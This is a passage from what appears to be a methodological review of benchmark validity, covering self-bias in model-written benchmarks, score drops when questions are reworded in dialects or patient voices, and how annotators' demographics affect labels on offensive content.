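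Training on the linguist-guided items did not improve models' performance on two outside datasets, MNLI-mismatched and ANLI. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the linguists had fixed the particular weaknesses they targeted but brought no more general gain. Nangia and colleagues likewise found no clear training benefit from their harder questions. The items can still be valid for testing, since test items don't have to be useful for training, but these results are a reason not to assume that harder items better measure the intended ability.

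None of these experiments compared writers by demographic background. Geva and colleagues distinguished writers by worker identifiers, and Parrish and colleagues recruited only in the United States. Researchers can't randomly assign nationality or age, but they could give writers from different groups the same instructions and pay, and randomly assign the source passages. Studies in which dialect speakers reword existing questions come closer, but the speakers don't choose the content.

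### Models that write their own exams

Language models are convenient for this kind of experiment because a researcher can give several of them the same prompt and have each write a whole benchmark. The results also matter in practice, since nearly a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included model-written items. If a model does unusually well on its own items, its developer could get an inflated score without intending to.

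Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding. Each model then took all the benchmarks. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided its accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models:

self-bias = (accuracy / reference average) on its own benchmark − (accuracy / reference average) on a human-written benchmark

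The average was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60% on both benchmarks, 0.103 would correspond to about 6 percentage points. The measure can be too low for a model that saw the human-written benchmark during training, because that inflates the second term. Yuan and colleagues found signs of this in some models.

They then looked for the source of the advantage by changing one component of a benchmark at a time. In mathematics, a model's bias was 0.092 when it replaced the answer keys of human-written questions with its own answers, and 0.021 when it only reworded the questions. To isolate the choice of questions, they had another model, o3-mini, reword the first model's questions and supply new keys in place of human annotators, which left a bias of 0.025. The three figures add up to more than the total bias, so they divide it only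 roughly, but wrong keys clearly contributed most. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the key often makes the same mistake when it takes the test, and the benchmark counts it as correct. The keys' share was even larger in language understanding, where they contributed 0.055 and the other two components less than 0.01 each.

Adding writers reduced self-bias far more than adding items, as generalizability theory would predict. When several models contributed equal shares, quadrupling the number of items left self-bias almost unchanged at 0.021. Increasing the number of writers from three to seven, with the number of items fixed, reduced it from 0.031 to 0.008.

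Self-bias can also change a ranking. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated each text into English, and the model that had written the text graded the translations. In the results averaged over the four languages, each model ranked itself first.

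Part of this advantage comes from the grading. When a program from outside the three model families graded the translations, each model still ranked higher on its own texts than on the others', by 0.12 of a place for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for Claude. When the models also did the grading, the figures were 0.26, 0.29 and 0.55. Writing the texts therefore accounted for most of GPT-4.1's advantage but little of Claude's.

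The writing advantage was close to zero when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. When they wrote in languages they handled less well, they used a narrow range of phrases. About 22% of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. Selecting the most varied texts reduced the advantage. On open-ended prompts in English, Gemini and Claude ranked themselves about where the other models ranked them, while GPT-4.1 still ranked itself 0.2 places higher than the others did.

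### Why other tests find little favouritism

Several other teams have looked for the same effect and found little or none. For *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to write 1,800 programming tasks, about a third each. They tested nine newer models, including relatives of all three writers. After controlling for the tested model, the writer, the programming language, and the task's type and length, they found no significant advantage for models on tasks written by a relative. The models' rankings on the three sets of tasks were also very similar, with correlations of at least 0.91.

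*RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge conversations, includes a test with much newer models as writers. It ranked 21 models on conversations written by GPT-5.5 and again on conversations written by Claude Opus 4.7. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.917, which rose to 0.979 when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were excluded. Most of the difference between the rankings therefore came from the positions of those two models, and the ranks of the others hardly changed.

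Some of the reassuring results come from weaker tests. In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), a benchmark about conflicting social duties, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first whether GPT-4.1 or Gemini had written the scenarios. This rules out an advantage large enough to put GPT-4.1 on top, but not a smaller one. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compares the average accuracy of the question writer's model family with that of all other models on the same benchmark. The differences were −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini and 2.00 for Claude, which the paper treats as close to zero. However, this difference would be positive for a strong family and negative for a weak one no matter who wrote the questions, so it can't show favouritism by itself.

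A better design compares a model's accuracy on questions written by its own family with its accuracy on questions written by other families, and adjusts for how hard each writer's questions are. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail to do this roughly. For an English computer-science benchmark, eight models from different families wrote the questions and twelve models answered them. The table shows each family's accuracy on its own questions minus its accuracy on the other seven families' questions, after subtracting how much easier its own questions were for all twelve models. All figures are rounded percentage points.

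| Family | Higher accuracy on its own questions | How much easier those questions were for all models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

Before the adjustment, six of the eight families seem to favour themselves. Afterwards, most of the differences are small and go in both directions. The adjustment is approximate, partly because the difficulty figures leave out open-ended questions. Claude's large disadvantage, which is the opposite of favouritism, may be real, but it is based on one model's answers to 243 questions, with a standard error of about 2.6 points.

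These studies disagree partly because they determined the correct answers differently. Wrong answer keys caused most of the effect that Yuan and colleagues found. Kumarappan and colleagues ran the models' code against hidden tests and had two people review every task, which made it less likely that a writer's mistake would be treated as correct. Zheng and colleagues also removed questions whose answer keys seemed wrong.

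The studies also differ in which models they tested. Yuan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tested models on items that the same model had written, whereas Kumarappan and colleagues tested newer models from the writer's family. A newer model may no longer make its predecessor's mistakes. Model families are also hard to separate, because developers train models on the output of competitors' models. *AutoCodeBench* (2025), a programming benchmark written with DeepSeek models, gives this as a reason such bias is becoming harder to measure. When DeepSeek-R1 screened the benchmark's problems, the scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved more than those of DeepSeek-V3.

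The evidence supports leaving the model that wrote the questions out of the ranking, or at least sharing the writing among models from several developers and having someone else check the answer keys. There is less reason to worry about other models from the same family as the writer. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) also found no significant family effect for questions meant to provoke biased answers.

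### What model writers have in common

Sharing the work among several models can't remove tendencies they all share. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared model-written questions with human ones from several sources. In three of the four comparisons, the models' questions were more specific and technical, while real users' questions were often general or vague. A benchmark written entirely by models might therefore include few questions like the one about the drinking age, where the difficulty is noticing what the user left out.

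*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compared human and model writers more directly. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new versions of two reading benchmarks, DROP, which requires arithmetic with facts from a passage, and CondaQA, which tests understanding of negation. It worked from the same kind of source passages as the originals, with prompts refined over several rounds. Sixteen language researchers compared samples without being told who had written them, and judged the model's questions valid slightly more often than the human ones, at 64.5% against 58.1% for CondaQA and 81.2% against 78.1% for DROP.

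Gill and colleagues removed invalid and ambiguous model-written items, then tested five models on both versions. On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the model-written questions, but the models' ranking stayed the same, so the effect of the writer is harmless if only the ranking matters. On CondaQA, the ranking changed. CondaQA's strictest score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly for all four versions of a passage.

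| Model | Human-written CondaQA | Model-written CondaQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the writer) | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% |
| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5% | 38.6% |

Llama fell from first place to last, although the researchers who read the questions had seen little wrong with either version. Judging by the percentages, each version had only 43 or 44 sets of passages, so each score has a standard error of about 7.5 points and some of the changes in ranking are probably due to chance. All three OpenAI models scored higher on the questions written by an OpenAI model, while the other two models scored lower. The questions could favour models from the same developer as their writer, or OpenAI's models may be better at the plainer questions that any model would write. A version written by another developer's model would help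 to distinguish these explanations.

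## Experiments that keep the problem and change the wording

The new questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote for CondaQA differed from the originals in both content and wording, so either could have changed the ranking. To separate the two, researchers can use a paired design, in which someone other than the original writer rewords each existing question, the answer keys stay the same, and the same models answer both versions. Any difference in score beyond chance then comes from the wording, provided that the rewording keeps the question's meaning.

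A small change in a model's benchmark score can hide many changed answers, because questions it newly gets right offset questions it newly gets wrong. For *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used grammatical rules to rewrite three benchmarks automatically in six varieties of English. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. GPT-4o mini scored 71.5% on the original questions and 68.7% on the version in Singaporean English, a drop of 2.8 points. It missed 11.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, which lowered its score by about 8 points, but gained about 5 points on questions it had originally got wrong.

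Pan and colleagues emphasise a reduction in accuracy of up to 20%, but this counts only questions that the model answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy on those questions starts at 100% and can only fall, and any rewording would probably make the model get some of them wrong. The net change across all questions is a fairer measure. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired results, uses only the questions whose result changed, and compares the number that went from right to wrong (*b*) with the number that went from wrong to right (*c*). The standard error of the net change is roughly √(*b* + *c*) / *n*, where *n* is the total number of questions. If rewording changes the result on 10% of 1,200 questions, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, about half that of comparing two separate sets of 1,200 questions at 70% accuracy.

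### Questions reworded by dialect speakers

The best-known experiment of this kind is ReDial, by Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. They hired 13 people who identified themselves as proficient speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with its own grammar, spoken mainly by Black Americans. These writers reworded 1,216 items in AAVE, drawn from seven benchmarks of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. They could change the phrasing but had to keep numbers, units, names and code. For example, "What is the shortest possible time to complete this task?" became "What the shortest time be to knock this task out?"

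A second speaker checked each new version for naturalness and edited it if necessary. People who did not speak the dialect then checked that the essential information was still there. Finally, GPT-4o judged three times whether each new version was equivalent to the original, and the researchers reread the items it rejected all three times. Faulty items went back to the speakers. These checks compare two texts side by side, which is easier than answering the new question without having seen the old one, so they can't establish that a reader with only the new version would reach the same answer.

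The average pass rate of 13 models fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. GPT-4o fell by 11.6 points, while o1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell by 2.6. Most of GPT-4o's drop came from one benchmark.

| Source of the items | Items | GPT-4o, standard English | GPT-4o, AAVE | Net items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 87.2% | 81.1% | 10 |
| MBPP (programming) | 150 | 70.0% | 70.7% | −1 |
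| Folio (logic) | 162 | 93.8% | 87.0% | 11 |
| LogicBench (logic) | 200 | 72.0% | 68.5% | 7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 150 | 93.3% | 94.7% | −2 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 150 | 93.3% | 91.3% | 3 |
| AsyncHow (planning) | 240 | 78.3% | 31.2% | 113 |
| All | 1,216 | 83.2% | 71.6% | 141 |

Without AsyncHow, GPT-4o's drop would have been 2.9 points. When GPT-4o was prompted to reason step by step, its drop on AsyncHow shrank from 47 points to 10, and its overall drop shrank to 4.3. The informal wording may have led GPT-4o to skip the intermediate steps that AsyncHow's planning problems require.

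The models' ranking changed little. The top six kept their order, as did the bottom three. Among the top three, the better models lost less (2.6 points for o1, 5.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.6 for GPT-4o), which widened the gaps between them. Llama-3-8B, the only model without a statistically significant drop, rose from tenth place to seventh.

Lin, Mao and colleagues then tested whether the models did worse on AAVE only because the text was unfamiliar. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a model. For Llama-3.1-70B, average perplexity was 9.4 for the standard questions and 17.5 for the AAVE ones. They added typos to the standard questions until their perplexity exceeded that of the AAVE versions. The two larger of the three models in this test still did worse on AAVE than on misspelled text of similar perplexity. Inserting AAVE grammar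 by rule also lowered scores, but mostly by less than the human rewording did. Phi-3-Mini, a small model, was the exception in both tests.

The human writers had therefore changed something that typos and grammatical rules did not. Lin, Mao and colleagues point to the dialect's conversational norms, such as writing "wrap it up" where the original said "encode the answer". Another possibility is that people rephrasing whole sentences make them ambiguous more often than rules that change single features do.

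Only one person reworded each item, so the writers' own habits could also matter. The 11 writers who disclosed their background were all 23 to 35 years old and had degrees, and nine were men. The writers were asked to write text that reflected the features of their dialect, so they may have used more of those features than they would when asking a chatbot for help.

### How large the gap is now

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, August 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Yang rebuilt ReDial from its sources, removed duplicates and corrected errors. One item had originally asked for a number in the "newman conway sequence", but an automatic replacement had overwritten the word "sequence" with a function name, which turned the request into nonsense. The new version had 1,200 multiple-choice items.

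With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in standard English and 88.0% in AAVE. The gap is only 3.1 points, but it means about a third more errors. GPT-5.5 Mini fell from 90.1% to 86.7%, and the six open models in the comparison lost between 1.5 and 5.7 points. On planning, where GPT-4o's score had collapsed, GPT-5.5 lost only 3.5 points. Because Yang changed the format, these figures can't be compared exactly with those from 2024, but there is no sign in them that the gap has closed since o1. A reasonable estimate for a strong model in 2026 is a loss of about three points on tasks like these. The comparison predates GPT-6.2 Astra.

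Yang also tested whether the accuracy gap comes from the way language models split text into chunks, since AAVE text tends to split into more chunks per word. When Yang made nine smaller models read the questions character by character instead, the gap widened for five and narrowed for four, so the splitting is probably not the main cause.

Automatic rewording has produced larger drops than these. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) had a language model convert 2,850 MMLU questions and 1,333 logic questions into African American English, following 11 grammatical features. Averaged over seven models, accuracy fell by 11 points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and technology, and 4 in logic. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in social science fell from 85.3% to 71.1%.

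Speakers of the dialect rated the realism of sample conversions at 8 out of 10, but this rating doesn't show whether the conversions kept the original meaning. When Zhou, Wan and colleagues converted questions back into standard English, 93.7% were equivalent to the originals. Some of the other 6.3% may have changed meaning only during the conversion back. Still, an error rate of this size could account for a good part of the smaller drops. Such errors might also matter more in law or philosophy, where an answer can depend on one precise term, than in a logic puzzle.

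### Non-native English

There is less evidence on how non-native English affects benchmark scores. GPT-4o mini scored between 1.2 and 3.1 points lower on the rule-based Indian and Singaporean English versions of the three benchmarks that Pan and colleagues used. But these are established national varieties that many people speak from childhood, and text made by a program that applies their grammar is a poor imitation of what someone still learning English would write.

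In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) examined fluency more directly, using 190,911 variants of real users' prompts for writing tasks. The 34 open models they tested gave substantially worse responses to the least fluent prompts than to the most fluent ones. The models did not copy misspellings, but their vocabulary and rhetoric resembled the user's. Some of this resemblance might help a user who prefers simple English. These results concern the quality of writing, so they can't be converted into a difference in scores on a benchmark with an answer key.

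For other tasks, learners' English seems to lower performance less. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) added typical user errors to translation instructions. Spelling errors reduced performance the most, while the simplified sentences typical of second-language speakers did not reduce it significantly. The errors mainly made models worse at following the instructions, not at translating. On a benchmark that requires answers in a fixed format, a non-native question writer's errors could therefore lower scores without making the problems harder.

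### Patients' words and clinicians' words

Medical benchmarks usually describe a case as a clinician would. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) took 1,000 questions based on the US medical licensing exam and used a language model to retell each case in three ways. One version used clinical language. In the other two, the patient told the story, one emphasizing money and work and the other drawing on family, tradition and metaphor.

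Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters averaged 63.5% on the clinical versions, 54.6% on those about money and work, and 53.1% on those with cultural framing. The pooled drop was 9.6 points, with a 95% interval from 8.2 to 11.0. In one case, the patient had Pick's disease, a form of dementia, and no hallucinations. In the cultural version, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis from the clinical version, but eight chose Lewy body dementia from the cultural one, apparently because they treated the metaphor as a sign of hallucinations.

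The versions differed in more than tone. The patients' stories were more than twice as long as the clinical versions, often added details such as home remedies, and gave the patient's age as a number only about half the time. The language model also wrote them at a higher temperature, a setting that makes output more varied. Singh and colleagues checked several of these differences. The drop was still 6.5 points on the 106 questions where both stories stated the age and added at most one relevant detail, and 6.8 points on 84 questions where the story included the entire original case description. However, they had no neutral version written at the higher temperature, and they don't claim that the patient's voice alone caused the drop.

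Xia (2026) came to the opposite conclusion with newer models in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*. Xia took 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital and presented each in six styles: neutral, very polite, poorly educated, anxious, dialectal and medically well informed. In Chinese, accuracy across the six styles ranged from 97.9% to 99.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 97.5% to 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 96.7% to 97.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Accuracy was just as stable in English.

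The contrast may arise because frontier models understand patients' wording better than small models do, or because Xia's cases, which covered common conditions with typical symptoms and complete information, were too easy to reveal a difference. Neither explanation fully accounts for it. Xia also tested MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model that scored only 54% to 58% in English, and its accuracy hardly varied with style either. This is weak evidence, because the model's answers were very inconsistent from one run to the next. Still, an earlier MedGemma of the same size was among the worst affected in the study by Singh and colleagues, scoring about 15 points lower on the harder of the two patient versions than on the clinical one.

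The results probably differ partly because the materials did. Xia kept the clinical facts fixed and changed how patients expressed them, whereas the stories by Singh and colleagues added metaphor and extra detail. Models may have little trouble with polite or colloquial wording, but a long story can mislead them. Testing frontier models on the longer stories would show how often they are still misled.

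### Making a question clearer

Rewording can also raise scores. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) worked with chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark written by specialists. After a language model rewrote the questions to remove ambiguity, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 13.9% to 37.2%. If clearer wording caused the whole increase, the original scores depended on the questions' unstated assumptions as much as on knowledge of science.

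Each question came with background text from the scientific literature. One language model removed the answer from that text, leaving what Majurski and Matuszek call answer-free context. A second model used this context to rewrite the question, with instructions to fill in background and state assumptions without giving the answer away. A model acting as judge then rated how similar the new question and answer were to the originals, and how far each question gave away its answer. Majurski and Matuszek discarded rewritten questions that differed too much from the original or gave away more of the answer. GPT-5-mini then received only the rewritten question.

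The main objection is that the rewriting model had also been given the correct answer and could have included a hint that the judge missed. An example from another benchmark in the study makes this plausible. The original question asks what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals, and the new one asks in which part of the electromagnetic spectrum such lasers operate. The answer-free context mentions the lasers but not the spectrum, so the mention of the spectrum presumably came from the answer. This change is partly legitimate because it specifies the kind of answer expected, which the original left out, but it also rules out many answers that a reader of the original might have considered.

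Majurski and Matuszek did check the context for leaks. Adding it to the original questions produced no consistent improvement across their benchmarks, which suggests that the answers were gone. But this test says nothing about hints in the rewritten questions. Two other results also weaken the case for clarity as the cause:

- On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the rewritten versions brought no consistent gain over the original questions with the context added. Background information might therefore explain much of the increase.
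- When the model under test had to rewrite each question itself before answering, the improvement disappeared. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that rewriting and answering work better as separate steps. A simpler explanation is that this model, unlike the separate rewriting model, presumably did not know the answer.

A fairer experiment would withhold the answer from the rewriting model. Researchers could also give the rewriting model a plausible wrong answer and see whether the tested models then chose that answer more often, which would be direct evidence that the rewrites contain hints. Until someone does this, the rise from 13.9% to 37.2% is better read as an upper limit on how much ambiguity lowered the score.

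### A flaw in the benchmark or a weakness in the model

A drop in score after rewording can mean that the new version is faulty or that the original hid a weakness in the model. Which is true depends on whether the new wording still leads a competent reader to the same answer. ReDial contains at least one doubtful case. A problem says that a man sold 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday. It then says that he sold 5 more boxes of gingerbread on Sunday than on Saturday, and adds "and 15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o took the 15 as a comparison with Saturday, which contradicts the first statement. Lin, Mao and colleagues treat this as a reasoning error, but many people would probably read the sentence the same way.

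The best check is to have people answer the reworded questions without seeing the originals, preferably people who speak the dialect. If they answer correctly and the model doesn't, the weakness is in the model. If they also do worse than on the standard version, the problem is in the rewording. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that people may misread some of the same constructions as models do, such as a double negative that a speaker intends as a single one. Some human evidence already exists in medicine. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changes in a patient's gender or language style altered models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'. That points to a weakness in the models, because the clinicians received the same changes.

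Some drops come from the scoring. GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise an AAVE instruction about what to name a function. A scoring program that looks for the function by name would reject the code even if the algorithm were correct. Besides diagnostic accuracy, Xia measured the share of each case's key medical terms that appeared in the models' responses. This share fell from 37.1% for neutral wording to 30.3% for the less educated style, a highly significant difference. The models had mostly kept the information but repeated the patient's words, such as "a heavy pressure in the chest" instead of "retrosternal crushing pain", so the scoring favoured patients who wrote like the people who had chosen the terms.

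If the new wording is sound and the scoring is fair, the meaning of a gap depends on the construct, which is what the benchmark is intended to measure. Singh and colleagues had each model rewrite the patient's story as a clinical description, without seeing the answer, and then answer from that description. Among the 11 models that could do this, the gap shrank from 9.8 points to 4.7, and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points. The models evidently failed to apply some of their medical knowledge to the patients' own accounts. The patients' wording would therefore add construct-irrelevant variance to a benchmark of medical knowledge. If the benchmark is instead intended to measure how well a model advises patients, clinical wording leaves out part of the construct and overstates the model's ability.

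The same reasoning applies when rewording raises scores. Adding "in the United States" to the drinking-age question would make it a better test of legal knowledge but a worse test of whether a model notices missing information.

Paired designs are least useful when ordinary users would leave out information that the answer depends on. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes real patients' questions as often short and lacking critical clinical context, while exam questions include everything needed for a single correct answer. If researchers shortened an exam question to match, the old answer key might no longer apply, and the best response could be a question about the patient's symptoms. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) needs no key because it compares a model's answers to technical and plain-language questions about the same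 clinical trials. This comparison can reveal sensitivity to wording, but it can't detect an error that the model makes in both answers.

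## Surveys of how labels differ between groups of annotators

The answer key of a benchmark for detecting offensive comments is usually the label that most of its annotators chose, so if groups of people label the same comments differently, the key depends on whom the benchmark's makers recruited. This differs from a medical exam question, where the key is a diagnosis that stays the same whoever describes the symptoms. Researchers can check whether groups label differently by using datasets that keep each annotator's labels separate and record the annotators' backgrounds. Some find clear differences between groups, while others find that background hardly matters, sometimes from the same ratings.

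### Ratings of offensive and unsafe text

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 people rate 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"). The annotators matched the US population in sex, age and race. Each rated about 50 comments, and each comment received 8.7 ratings on average. The ratings are part of the POPQUORN dataset. The table shows how much groups differed when they rated the same comments.

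| Group | Compared with | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Black | White | +0.29 |
| Asian | White | +0.10 |
| Hispanic or Latino | White | −0.30 |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.31 |
| Non-binary | Men | −0.24 |
| Women | Men | −0.02 |
| Graduate degree | High school | +0.05 |

The differences between men and women and between education levels were not statistically significant. The other differences were modest on a five-point scale, and they may have been larger than on a typical set of comments because Pei and Jurgens included many borderline comments, where they expected background to matter most.

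Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with scores the same comments had received in an earlier project. White annotators' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the earlier scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens took this as a sign that mostly White annotators had produced the earlier scores. But the number of annotators in each group can also explain the gap. A representative panel of nine Americans includes about six White people and one Black person, and an average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. Given the annotators' low overall agreement (0.29 on a scale similar to kappa), this difference in numbers alone would lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

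Annotators' political views also affect labels, and the direction of the effect depends on the text. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reports that Sap and colleagues (2022) found conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but texts in African American English as more toxic. Averaging over both kinds of text would partly cancel these differences, so a small average difference can hide larger ones. People also tend to be more sensitive to attacks on their own group, as Goyal and colleagues (2022) found among LGBTQ annotators who rated homophobic content.

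In most of these datasets, each annotator sees only a few of the items. But in DICES-350, a collection of 350 conversations between people and chatbots, nearly all of the 104 annotators rated the safety of every conversation. In *Learning Who Disagrees*, Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how much annotators would disagree about each conversation, and its predictions correlated with the actual disagreement at 0.75. Race and age had the most weight in the model, both on DICES-350 and on a dataset of politically offensive text. But a trait's weight in a predictive model doesn't show how much the groups' labels differ.

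### Tasks that are supposed to have a right answer

POPQUORN also includes a reading test. Pei and Jurgens gave 459 people questions from SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark in which the reader highlights the answer in a passage, though some questions have no answer there. They scored each response from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the answer key. People with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had only finished high school, and people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than those aged 18 to 25. Black annotators scored 0.03 lower than White annotators, and Hispanic annotators 0.09 lower. Pei and Jurgens relate the racial gaps to unequal access to education and economic opportunity in the United States.

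Some of these gaps may have little to do with reading ability. Pei and Jurgens examined 50 questions with imperfect scores and found that annotators had mostly located the right answer but highlighted more text than the answer key included. Groups may differ in how they interpret the convention for how much to highlight. On 8 of the 50 questions, annotators lost points for correct answers because the key was wrong.

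Natural language inference, the task in MNLI, is deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most benchmarks accept inferences a reasonable person would make, even if they aren't logically certain, and these can depend on where the person lives. Huang and Yang (2023) found that American and Indian annotators differed on inferences that involve culture. Suppose, for example, that the first sentence says a bride wore red and the second says she broke with tradition. An American might think the second sentence probably follows, while an Indian might think the opposite, without either making a mistake in reasoning.

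Annotators' individual habits also produce differences in labels in this task. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines an inference dataset labeled by four annotators. One chose "neutral" most often and "follows" least often, and another chose "contradiction" most often. If these two had come from different countries, someone might have mistaken their habits for national differences.

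Many inference datasets have too narrow a group of annotators to separate these causes. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own data. Of the 22 people recruited for its inference labels, 14 were first-year master's students in computer science, five were hired researchers, and three were among the paper's authors. Their first languages varied, but their education and professions were similar.

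### Studies that find almost no effect

Biester and colleagues (2022) compared men's and women's labels on four language tasks, including inference, and found no significant differences. This fits the tiny gender difference in POPQUORN. For race and age, the best-known null results come from studies of whether giving a model a person's background improves its predictions of that person's labels, rather than whether labels differ between groups.

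Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether adding annotators' demographic groups to a model improved its predictions of their toxicity ratings. They used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 Americans. Their basic model learned each annotator's habits from that person's earlier ratings. They then added components for groups that shared a gender, age band, level of education or sexual orientation and, as a control, for groups assigned at random. For women, the model's F1 score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. The differences were not significant for any of the four traits.

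In this experiment, group membership added nothing once the model had about 20 of a person's own ratings to learn from. But those ratings already reflect any effect of the person's background on how they label, so the result could be the same even if the groups differ.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets with 2,614 annotators, including POPQUORN and DICES-350, and trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings. When the test included only annotators the model had never seen, adding their gender, age, race and education barely improved its predictions. When the same annotators appeared in training and testing, the traits seemed to help, but nearly all of the improvement came from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. A unique combination identified the person, so the model could recall their earlier ratings. The traits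 gave no consistent improvement for people who shared their combination with many others.

There is also a statistical reason to doubt some of the positive findings. Pei and Jurgens's analysis allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being stricter than others, so it treated 50 ratings by one strict person as independent evidence about that person's group. The same problem arises when one question writer contributes many items. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2 after allowing for the comments, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8, and standard errors should be about 3.3 times as large. The gap between Black and Asian annotators is 0.18 points, four times its published standard error of 0.045, but this correction would raise the standard error to about 0.15, and the gap could then easily be due to chance.

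Maurer and colleagues reanalysed the POPQUORN ratings, adjusting for how strict each annotator was, and no direct effect of any trait remained. Their deliberately cautious method considers a very large number of possible effects at once and shrinks the small and uncertain ones towards zero, so it could miss a real difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points among 262 people. POPQUORN is best read as giving reasonable estimates of the racial and age gaps, but with far less certainty than the original analysis suggests.

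### How much of the variation comes from background

In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each of which six people had labelled as sexist or not. They concluded that the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in labels and demographic factors for only 8%, but the variances they report do not support this split.

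| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 79% |
| Annotators | 5.54 | 13% |
| Language | 0.30 | 1% |
| Remainder | 3.29 | 8% |

The 92% is the sum of the first three rows (the rounded shares come to 93%), so it includes differences between annotators. The remaining 8% comes from a constant, π²/3, that every statistical model of this type includes whatever the data, so it does not reflect the annotators' backgrounds. The table excludes the effects of gender, age, ethnicity, education and region because the analysis estimated them separately and then measured the variation that was left.

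In the table, the tweet itself accounts for the most variation in labels, which is unsurprising because most people agree on the clear cases. Among people who label the same tweet, lasting differences between individuals make up 5.54 / (5.54 + 3.29), or 63%, of the remaining variation. These differences persist after the analysis accounts for the recorded traits, so they are mostly personal or reflect something that nobody recorded.

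Annotators' backgrounds may matter mainly for certain kinds of text. Maurer and colleagues tested this by combining annotators' traits with more than 300 linguistic features of the comments in four datasets. In POPQUORN, a higher number of hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In a hate-speech dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An analysis of age alone would average these opposite effects and could find no effect.

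Such combined effects are hard to measure reliably. The third dataset, D3CODE, has 4,309 annotators from several countries. Maurer and colleagues divided them at random into two halves with similar mixes of backgrounds and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. Their cautious threshold must account for some of the mismatch, since an effect near the threshold can pass in one half and fail in the other. Even so, a single finding about a group such as older women with degrees deserves little trust if it comes from only a few hundred annotators.

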